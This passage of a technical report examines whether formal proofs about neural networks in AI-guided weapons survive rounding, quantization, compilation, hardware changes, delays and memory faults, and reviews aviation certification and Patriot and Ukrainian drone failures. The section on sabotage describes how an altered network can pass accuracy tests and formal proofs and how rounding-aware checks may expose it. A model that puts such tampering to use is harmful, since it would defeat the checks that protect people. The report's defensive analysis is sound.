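Other tools tend to lose more proofs when they account for rounding. ERAN, an older verifier, could show that 41.26% of the photographs were robust and correctly labelled when it ignored 32-bit rounding, but only 3.00% when it allowed for most of that rounding. Murray's method fell from 35.95% to 27.52% on the same measure. Manino and colleagues translate networks into ordinary program code and check the code. Their approach has reached networks of 170,000 parameters, but the tools solve few of those problems.

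In 16-bit arithmetic, neither Murray's method nor ERAN certified any images. Some chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits, which reduces rounding error. Murray expects that modelling this would make useful proofs possible, but leaves it to future work.

### Accident and sabotage

An accidental rounding error changes a network's decision only when two scores nearly tie. If one score leads by 0.5 and the errors are around 0.000001, the order in which the computer adds numbers doesn't affect the decision. The danger is greater in a closed loop, where the vehicle may pass through many near-ties in a single flight. ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest of five scores, so a rounding error during a near-tie could replace a weak left turn with a strong right one.

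If the network gives a continuous command instead, the analyst can treat rounding as one more disturbance, like wind. In the earlier example, the drone halved its sideways error each second, and the error stayed within 0.2 metres despite gusts. If rounding shifts each correction by up to a millimetre, that limit rises to 0.202 metres. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses this problem for neural network controllers that must stay safe indefinitely under finite precision.

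Sabotage differs from ordinary rounding error because the saboteur can choose how large the errors are and when they matter. That requires access to the network, which a developer, a subcontractor or an intruder on their computers might have. Studies by Murray and Szász's group show that a sabotaged network can pass both an accuracy test and a formal proof. A digital signature can confirm that the weapon carries the weights the verifier analysed, but this doesn't help if somebody altered them before the analysis.

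A check that accounts for rounding offers some protection. Murray's certifier did not certify any image at the standard sizes for the altered networks. This doesn't prove sabotage, since the method also fails to certify many legitimate images, but a network that loses all its certificates once rounding is included needs an explanation. A proof that treats arithmetic as exact would not reveal this loss.

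### Quantized networks

Small processors often cannot run a full 32-bit network fast enough or without draining the battery. Quantization replaces the network's numbers with shorter ones, often 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. Engineers choose a step size, divide each number by it, round to the nearest integer and replace anything outside the range with the nearest limit. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) studies an 8-bit format in which values inside the network come in steps of 1/64 and stop just short of 4. In that format, 1.23 becomes 1.234 and 5 becomes 3.98.

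Integer arithmetic avoids the order problem because adding whole numbers is exact, so every order gives the same total as long as the total fits in the processor's register. A 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 100,000 products of 8-bit numbers. The processor still rounds when it shortens the total for the next layer, but this always happens at the same step, and a verifier programmed with the same rounding rule can reproduce it exactly.

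The quantized network is a different function from the original. Suppose a drone brakes whenever the score 0.340a − 0.337b is above zero, where a and b are between 0.5 and 1 and a is at least as large as b. The score is always at least 0.003a, so the original network provably brakes on every such input. If the weights are stored as 8-bit integers in steps of 1/127, both 0.340 and 0.337 round to 43 steps. The score is then exactly zero when a equals b, and the drone doesn't brake.

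Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How many bits does it take to quantize your neural network?*, showed that real networks have the same problem. A robust network may lose its robustness when quantized, and one that isn't robust may gain it. Adding bits does not always improve robustness, so a proof for a 10-bit network guarantees nothing about an 8-bit or a 12-bit one. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, suspected from their own tests that fewer bits make a network less robust. That may be true as a tendency, but it would not prove that any particular network is robust.

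The safest course is to verify the quantized network itself. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) point out in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* that tools built for ordinary networks may be unsound here because they leave out the rounding between layers. Their methods ran orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones, but they also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, which experts believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems.

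For properties made of linear conditions, such as ranges for speed and distance, verification is NP-complete with or without quantization. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) attributes the extra difficulty in the earlier proof, which many readers had blamed on quantization, to properties that could refer to individual bits. Having finitely many values doesn't make the problem easy, because five 8-bit inputs already have about a trillion combinations.

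Another option is to keep the proof about the original network and bound how much the quantized network's scores can differ from the original's. If each score can change by at most 0.7 in either direction, the decision stays the same wherever the best score leads by more than 1.4. Debbas and colleagues computed such bounds for 6-, 8- and 10-bit versions of ten ACAS Xu networks and compared them with bounds from the faster part of QEBVerif. The table gives the average width of the bounds when all five inputs can vary at once. The left column shows the variation in the distance input in feet.

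| Variation in distance | Width, new method | Width, QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|
| ±700 ft | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| ±1,400 ft | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| ±3,100 ft | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| ±4,500 ft | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| ±6,100 ft | 705.6 | 435.0 |

Each calculation took less than a second on average, but the bounds become very loose as the input set grows. Most of that looseness comes from the method, not quantization. At ±4,500 feet, the new method's bounds differ by less than 0.3% between the 6-bit and 10-bit versions, although the 10-bit network is a much closer copy of the original. Splitting the input set into small pieces would tighten the bounds but multiply the number of calculations. Debbas and colleagues measured only the width of the bounds, so their results do not show how many advisories would provably stay the same.

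*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) presents a quantization method that guarantees the quantized network keeps all of the original's classifications, including the mistaken ones. The method reduces computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. Murray counts this work among the comparisons that treat both networks' arithmetic as exact, so it remains open whether the guarantee holds under floating-point rounding.

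At the extreme, engineers can reduce every neuron's output to a single bit. Each neuron then only counts how many of its conditions hold and checks whether the count reaches a threshold. No floating-point numbers remain, and a solver for logical formulas can analyse the whole network. Large networks are still hard to analyse, and even the winner of the 2026 competition left some properties of the one-bit traffic-sign networks unsettled.

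Proofs about one-bit networks are easier for others to check than proofs about the competition's other networks. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that writes out its reasoning and a separate, formally verified program that checks it. They obtained checked proofs for 99% of a set of robustness questions where the property held, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. During development, the checker also exposed a bug in their solver.

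## Does a proof carry over to the compiled program and the weapon's hardware?

A proof about a neural network carries over to a weapon only if every step from the verified model to the running program preserves the proved property. Researchers rarely check this. Cordeiro and colleagues write that most publications on neural network verification implicitly assume that a guarantee about the file the verifier read also holds for the network its developers built. The gap between the verified model and the running program comes from rounding and quantization, from software that rewrites the network before it runs on the chip, and from chips that run late, suffer memory faults or get replaced.

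### From training code to exchange file

Engineers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to ONNX, a file format that many programs can read. Most verifiers take the ONNX file as their input, so the verified model is a translation of the trained network. Different software translates the network again to produce the weapon's program.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the export as largely manual, unverified and prone to error. The file format, ONNX, also leaves room for interpretation. Its one-sentence description of convolution, in which a network slides a small filter across an image, is that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output. The file does not specify the order of the additions. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) adds that ONNX does not define what happens when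 a result exceeds the range of its number format. A signed 8-bit integer cannot go above 127, so one program may compute 127 + 1 as 127, the highest possible score, while another wraps around to −128, the lowest.

Valot's team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, exported two neural networks for helicopters and had to change the files before any code generator would accept them. None of the generators supported the main type of layer in one network, which estimates the helicopter's weight, so the engineers rebuilt that network by hand in another tool. A proof about an exported file does not cover a rebuilt model until somebody shows that the two are equivalent.

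Retraining can prevent a proof from carrying over even before the network is compiled. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which the same training run gave accuracies that differed by 2.9% on different platforms. A manufacturer that retrains from the same code and data may therefore get a different network, which would need a new proof.

### What compilers and libraries change

A compiler turns the network into instructions for a processor and may restructure the calculation to make it faster. For instance, many networks apply their weights in one layer and rescale the result in the next. Software often merges the two layers, replacing

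(w·x + b)·s + t with (s·w)·x + (s·b + t).

The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic, but the processor rounds at different points.

Many processors can compute x·y + z with a single instruction that rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a drone brakes if 1.24 × 4.56 − 5.65 is above zero, and its processor keeps three significant digits. The exact product is 5.6544. With two instructions, the processor rounds this to 5.65, subtracts 5.65 and gets 0, so the drone does not brake. With the combined instruction, it gets 0.0044 and the drone brakes. Valot and colleagues explain that an optimising compiler may or may not use the combined instruction.

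Some choices are made only when the program runs. A processor can compute a convolution with a plain loop, a large matrix multiplication, or a method that needs fewer multiplications. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, ONNX Runtime, a common program for running ONNX files, gives users no way to specify which method is used, and researchers have seen graphics chips alternate between algorithms. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) notes that deployment software usually also assigns parts of the work to the available accelerators while the program runs.

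Compilation normally changes a network's outputs very little. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) compared networks with their compiled versions and found that compilation changed at least some of each network's outputs, but by no more than about 0.000001, and didn't change the predictions.

The software that prepares images can matter much more. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy differed by 6% between devices when researchers compared the whole process, including camera noise and image processing. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) concludes from the same study that a network's accuracy offline does not guarantee its accuracy on a device. A verifier that starts from already processed images does not analyse this software.

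### Checking the program itself

Engineers could avoid many of these translation problems by proving the property for the code that will run. Software verifiers, which programmers already use on device drivers and similar code, can catch errors that a proof about the mathematical network would miss. For example, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but a 32-bit program for it returns 0.9375 when x is 15 and a smaller value, 0.93749994, when x is 15.00000286.

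Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that each contain a neural network or part of one. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%. They gave no verdict on the rest, usually because they exceeded 15 minutes of processor time, ran out of memory or did not support a function in the program. The table shows results for the two tools with the most correct verdicts. The researchers help develop one of them, ESBMC.

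| Code to verify | Programs | ESBMC correct | CBMC correct | CBMC wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 72 | 69 | 7 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 27 | 23 | 33 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 25 | 22 | 33 |
| Small networks built for the test | 380 | 38 | 177 | 48 |
| Networks from the verification competition | 331 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

ESBMC made no mistakes, but it reached no verdict on any of the competition networks, which have only 64 to 512 neurons. Across all eight tools, 215 of the 225 wrong verdicts were false alarms. The other ten, all from PeSCo, reported a faulty program as safe, which would be the more dangerous mistake in a weapon.

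Software verifiers perform poorly on whole networks because they track every operation bit by bit. A neural network verifier can treat a ReLU neuron as two straight lines and bound a whole layer at once. A software verifier like ESBMC turns the program into a logical formula, in which each 32-bit multiplication takes thousands of elementary steps, and searches for values that violate the property. Doubling the width of a network's layers roughly quadruples the number of multiplications. In one group of 108 test programs, ESBMC completed proofs only for networks with four neurons per layer. For wider networks it sometimes found a violation, which requires only one bad input.

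Many of the false alarms came from functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied this code, CBMC and a tool called Pinaka gave far fewer wrong verdicts, but neither solved many more problems. The 2025 version of ESBMC settled 231 programs correctly and ten incorrectly, while the 2026 version settled only 114, all correctly.

Competition tools had found violations in 208 of the cases that the team translated into C. When the team ran the violating inputs through the C programs, two of the violations disappeared. In those two cases, the mathematical model erred on the safe side by showing a violation that the C program did not have, but the same kind of mismatch could also hide a real violation.

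### The same network on different chips

AI-guided weapons can contain ordinary commercial processors. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian strike drone that uses AI to find targets, carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer module with a graphics chip. The measurements below come from other devices, so they show what can happen on such hardware but don't establish what happens in the V2U.

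*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on 75 computers with x86 processors, the type in most PCs and servers. They all ran the same program and network but produced up to 26 different sets of outputs. The outputs varied with the chips' instruction sets, because chips that process more numbers at once add them in a different order. In related work, researchers constructed images that received different labels on different chips.

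Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi computers with three types of ARM processor, the family found in most phones and small devices. With the standard software, all 1,000 outputs matched to the last bit. They then changed only the library that did the calculations, on the same hardware. Every 32-bit output changed, though none of the predicted labels did. On average, only about the first 15 of 23 binary digits still agreed.

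After conversion to 8-bit integers, the outputs were identical on every Raspberry Pi and with either library. Two larger networks also matched on 500 photographs each, although the two processors used different instructions. Some x86 chips can give different outputs because they add products of 8-bit integers in pairs and store each sum as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Two products of 255 × 127 should add up to 64,770, but these chips store 32,767. A proof that assumed exact integer sums would not apply to them.

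Graphics chips and neural accelerators may be less predictable. *MLVC* (2026), a study of video compression, tested a quantized network on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm devices. The network's 8-bit integers were expected to remove the differences, but no two graphics chips or accelerators gave identical outputs. The study used random inputs and did not include Nvidia modules. Still, given this result, a manufacturer has good reason not to assume that the Raspberry Pi result holds for a drone's accelerator.

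A comparison that succeeded on one chip can therefore fail on its replacement. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* notes that devices can stay in service for more than five years and that users commonly run old and new hardware together. Weapons may spend much longer in storage, and a manufacturer may substitute another processor when the original goes out of production. In the Raspberry Pi study, one software package crashed on the three older boards because they lacked processor instructions it needed.

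Some failures are harder to notice than a crash. In another test, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra asked for a specialised library, and the software accepted the request without an error but ran its standard code. They found this in the detailed logs and discarded the results. A manufacturer that missed it might believe it had compared two implementations when it had run the same one twice.

### Correct answers that arrive late

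A proof's guarantee can fail even when the network's outputs are correct, if they arrive too late. The braking drone's proof allowed a delay of 0.2 seconds. Suppose the camera takes 0.05 seconds, the network 0.1 and the brakes 0.05. If the processor overheats and cuts its clock speed to a quarter, the network takes 0.4 seconds and the total delay reaches 0.5 seconds, which uses up the whole 6-metre margin. Comparing outputs would not reveal the problem, because each one is still exactly correct.

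The proof needs an upper limit on the network's worst-case execution time, the longest it can ever take to run. For a simple processor, engineers can calculate this limit by analysing the program's instructions. The calculation is much harder for graphics chips and processors with several cores, because programs that run at the same time compete for memory and slow one another down. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives "very complex interference mechanisms" as one reason its existing hardware guidance does not cover graphics chips.

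A manufacturer can measure the time instead, ideally in a hot enclosure with the video link, navigation and every other program running. This would probably reveal overheating. But the drone's proof assumes a fixed time limit, and a test may not produce the longest possible time.

### Damaged memory

Radiation, a hardware fault or a deliberate attack can flip a bit in memory, and the effect depends on which bit flips. The quantized drone in the previous section stored both weights as 43 steps of 1/127 and braked when the first weighted input exceeded the second. Flipping the lowest bit of the first weight changes 43 to 42. Flipping its sign bit instead gives −85, which makes the score negative for every allowed input, so the drone never brakes. If the weight were stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, a single flipped bit could turn 0.34 into about 10³⁸.

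Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, argue that such faults, along with differences in arithmetic and the effects of quantization, break guarantees when developers move networks from computers and servers to small devices. Two of the three researchers work at Galois, an American company, and DARPA and a US Navy research centre funded the work. In their tests on image classifiers, quantization errors were rare and hard to predict, but serious when they occurred. The short paper does not report how often a guarantee failed, and the tests did not involve weapons.

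Kushner and colleagues propose computing the leading digits of each number first and stopping once there are enough to decide a comparison. A ReLU, for example, depends first on whether a sum is positive and only then on its exact value. In one network, the first block of digits decided about 92% of 8.9 million comparisons. Exact ties were difficult because equal numbers never differ, however many digits the computer produces, and one comparison needed 1,151 blocks. The team has working software but is still developing the chip design, which would process the leading digits in triplicate to protect them from flipped bits.

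Simpler protection already exists. Error-correcting memory typically repairs one flipped bit in each stored word and detects two, but it does not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic. A weapon can also keep three copies of its weights and use the majority value. As with duplicate sensors, this fails if one cause damages several copies, or if someone altered the weights before they were copied.

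### Showing that two programs agree

The most direct check is to run the verified model and the weapon's program on the same inputs and compare their outputs bit by bit. This takes little effort and should catch many export mistakes, but it covers only the inputs tested.

Valot and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail at which engineers can describe a network. The least detailed gives only the formulas. The next adds the number formats and what happens when a number is too large, and the third fixes the order of every operation. The most detailed also states how the processor carries out each operation, including how it rounds and where it keeps intermediate results. Two programs that agree at this level give identical outputs. Getting them to agree takes a lot of work, because engineers have to reconstruct how the training framework calculates, and their work applies to only one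 version of the framework. Fixing the order of operations also rules out some of the parallel shortcuts that make a network fast enough for a small processor.

Integer sums do not depend on the order of addition, so an integer network's outputs can match across processors for all inputs, not just the tested ones. The Raspberry Pi tests support this reasoning, but the x86 exception shows that someone must also check the chip's instructions. A proof about the integer version applies to the program on any processor that adds exactly and follows the same rounding rule.

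Another option is to accept small differences and allow a margin for them, as with the bounds on quantized scores. If somebody proves that the compiled program's output never differs from the network's by more than ε, the verifier has to prove the property of the network with a margin of ε.

Valot and colleagues use a statistical version of this idea. Their weight estimator could be wrong by at most 1.0 on the test data, and the trained network's largest error was 0.55, so this requirement left about 0.44 for the implementation. A stricter requirement, on how well the estimates followed variations in weight, left only 0.008. They compared the trained network with several implementations on 4,288 samples:

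| Implementation | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, Intel server | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point, embedded PowerPC chip | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers, Intel server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| Standard 16-bit floating point, Intel server | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, Intel server | 0.02 | No |

The embedded chip did well, though the engineers had switched off compiler optimisation for it. The result covers only the samples, not every possible input, so it cannot by itself extend a formal proof to the compiled program. Valot and colleagues leave proving a limit to future work.

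A verified compiler can help a proof carry over to the compiled program. CompCert's developers used a proof assistant to prove that the machine instructions their C compiler produces behave as the C program specifies. Their proof does not cover the earlier translation from the trained network into C, or code for a graphics chip, which other compilers produce. A drone that runs its network on a Jetson's graphics chip would therefore gain little from CompCert, while one that runs a small network on a simple processor could gain much more.

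### What civil aviation asks for

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) describes DO-178C, the main standard for showing that civil aircraft software does what its designers intended. The standard sets objectives according to the damage a failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for failures with no effect on safety. Engineers can normally trace conventional code back to a written requirement, but they can't do this for an individual weight in a neural network.

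The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It divides development into two phases. In the first, engineers train a network, verify it and write an unambiguous description of it. In the second, they turn the description into a program on the aircraft's hardware and show that the program keeps the properties they verified.

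EASA likewise separates the trained model from the "inference model" that runs on the aircraft. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, asks the manufacturer for evidence at each step:

| Step | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|
| Optimisation after training, such as quantization | Document it and assess its effect on behaviour |
| Conversion to another format | Identify each change and confirm that it does not affect behaviour |
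| Writing the program | Set limits on memory, delay and worst-case execution time |
| Comparison with the trained model | Verify that the required properties still hold, within stated tolerances |
| Move to a different platform | Assess differences in hardware and software, such as mathematical libraries |
| Final program | Repeat the tests of performance, stability and robustness |
| Integration | Test on the intended hardware and with the sensors connected |

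EASA expects the comparison with the trained model to need special methods, such as formal proof. A manufacturer that verifies all the required properties on the final hardware does not have to analyse the platform differences separately.

The rules are still unfinished. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to American regulators, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists it as a draft and now aims for 31 December 2026. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, then published a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no person present.

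Weapons manufacturers could follow the same process voluntarily, but civil guidance would not yet cover an armed drone like the V2U. EASA's Issue 02 states that graphics chips need hardware guidance that nobody has yet written. Valot and colleagues also note that Issue 02 and the draft standard apply only to functions whose failure would be "major" or "minor", the less serious categories in aviation. Neither document would cover a function whose failure could send a drone into a hospital.

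## What happened when fielded weapons met conditions they were not built for?

Fielded weapons have failed, sometimes fatally, when they ran for longer, met different traffic or lost signals that their designers had counted on. The best-documented failures involve the Patriot air-defence system, which ran conventional software, and no public record suggests that any weapon described below relied on a proof about a neural network. These cases therefore cannot show how a verified network performs in war, but they illustrate problems that a neural network would not remove, including how operating assumptions fail, who finds out, and how long a warning takes to reach the crew.

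### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

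When Patriot's radar detects an object that could be a Scud, the computer predicts where it will be next. It then processes only the echoes from a window, called the range gate, around that point. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time puts the window in the wrong place.

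The battery's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which is exact. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, which has no exact binary form because its digits (0.000110011...) go on for ever. The computer scientist Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the converted time was behind by

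360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds.

GAO lists the error for different running times. The last column below scales up a measurement from Israeli Patriot batteries, whose windows had shifted by 20% after eight hours.

| Hours running | Time error | Shift of window | Shift as share of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m | 120% |
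| 72 | 0.2472 s | 494 m | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, which takes about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. The percentages don't depend on which speed is used, because they come from the Israeli measurement.

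Rounding alone should not have caused this failure. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the recorded times of both pulses are too small by the same proportion, nearly all of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels 2 millimetres. But when programmers updated the software to handle fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion to only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. According to Skeel, the computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second.

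Even this combination was harmless in the conditions Patriot's designers expected. They built it to shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour in Europe, and expected each battery to move after a few hours of operation. After five hours, the window would have shifted by about 12.5%, and a Scud would still have been inside it. In the Gulf, the Army placed batteries in permanent positions and left them running. The numerical fault became fatal because a battery ran for days without a restart, which would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero.

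The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software in Alabama, received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack:

| Date (February 1991) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The office receives the Israeli data |
| 16 | It releases corrected software |
| 21 | It warns users that "very long run times" could shift the window |
| 25 | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

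The warning did not define "very long". Army officials told GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target, so they saw no need for more detail. They also never used the Israeli data to calculate when tracking would fail. Eight hours of running caused a 20% shift, so by simple proportion 20 hours would cause the 50% shift at which tracking fails. The battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its crew must have started it around the day of the warning or earlier.

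The crew could easily have known how long the Patriot battery had been on, but could not easily have known that this mattered. They also could not directly see that the window had moved. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided against portable ones because they feared the recorders would cause a shutdown. The Israelis had found the fault by using recorders.

A proof about Patriot's tracking that treated arithmetic as exact would have missed the fault. A proof that included rounding but covered the software before its update would have been correct about a program that was no longer running. An analysis of the updated program could have guaranteed that the target stays inside the window if the battery has run for less than 20 hours. The crew at Dhahran could have checked that condition with a watch, but the guarantee would have helped them only if it had reached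 them instead of staying on file in Alabama.

Tracking the Scud might still not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot could hit Scuds at all.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace.

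The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer classified objects by their flight path and by whether they answered an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge. Its flight criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent.

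The aircraft also failed to answer the challenge, most probably because its IFF equipment had lost power. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so the two airmen did not know about the fault and could not follow the procedure for flying with a broken IFF. Ground staff had checked Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before the flight and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission.

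The Patriot crew could not tell a missile from a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, because neither answers an identification signal. Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, might have helped, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

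The inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 answer would have prevented both the classification and the launch. Suppose a manufacturer had proved that Patriot does not classify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile if the aircraft answers the Mode 4 challenge. The theorem may well have been true that night, but only vacuously, because the Tornado did not answer.

The institutions involved already knew this assumption was weak. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war and in many earlier training exercises. Its task force wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. *Machine Failing* (2024), an academic study of military software accidents, adds that testers had already identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that the Army neither corrected the problem nor included it in operators'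 training. The people in the cockpit and the control station that night could not see that the assumption had failed.

Investigators also disagreed about what had gone wrong. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's IFF. The British inquiry listed that failure as one of eight contributing factors, along with Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement and aircraft route planning.

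### A safeguard with its own assumption

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this order contributed to the next shooting.

On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a launch, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, so a Patriot missile took off. Its seeker searched for the ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the Patriot destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

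Central Command gave a slightly different account in its summary, which appears in a press report held by the AI Incident Database. It said that a battery and its coordination centre both mistook the jet itself for a missile. In Hawley's version, the safeguard worked only if the officer giving the order remembered which mode the batteries were in. The officer either didn't know or forgot in the rush, and nothing looked wrong until the launch.

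An engineer at Patriot's manufacturer told Hawley that the automatic mode's firing logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, and a mistaken launch would matter much less in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is far more air traffic. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

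### What 41,000 flights do to a small error rate

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. A guarantee that at least 99.99% of friendly flights would be safe from it would still have been met, because it would have allowed about four losses.

Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements were against enemy missiles and two were against friendly aircraft. The share of friendly aircraft was this high because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. In a war with thousands of incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same error rate per flight might have caused no such losses. This calculation is rough, since many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. Still, an error rate is of little use to a commander who doesn't know how much friendly traffic to expect.

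The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited the heavy missile attacks they assumed but were a poor match for Iraq. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged a similar bias in crew training. Operators had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft. Unlike the fault in the Tornado, this mismatch was visible to anyone who compared the daily flight schedule with the number of Iraqi launches.

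The Army later changed its procedures and taught crews to question the system. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. The same problem occurs with other air-defence systems. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

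### Jamming and AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The drones in Ukraine are more relevant to neural network proofs than Patriot is, because many use learned image recognition, but the evidence about them is much weaker. It comes mostly from combat footage and from soldiers, officials and manufacturers, who seldom give hit rates and have reasons to exaggerate or conceal them.

In the most common design, the drone's software locks on to a target the pilot has picked and can finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. This assumes the link lasts until the drone is close enough to lock on. Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War, reports two problems with this assumption. The head of a Ukrainian drone company said in 2024 that Russian forces had put their jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so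 drones struggled to stay connected from launch. Another manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

Simple geometry makes the second problem plausible. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree view and an image 640 pixels wide. At 500 metres the image spans a kilometre, so a 7-metre vehicle covers four or five pixels. At 100 metres it covers about 22. If the software needs to be within 100 metres to lock on and jamming cuts the link at 500, a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour will travel for about 14 seconds without a pilot or a target lock. A proof that the tracker never loses a target once locked would not apply during that time, because the tracker has not yet locked on.

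When jamming disrupts the radio link, the pilot at least sees the failure because the picture breaks up. Both armies responded by buying more drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. This removed the assumption that the radio link would work, instead of making the software tolerate its loss.

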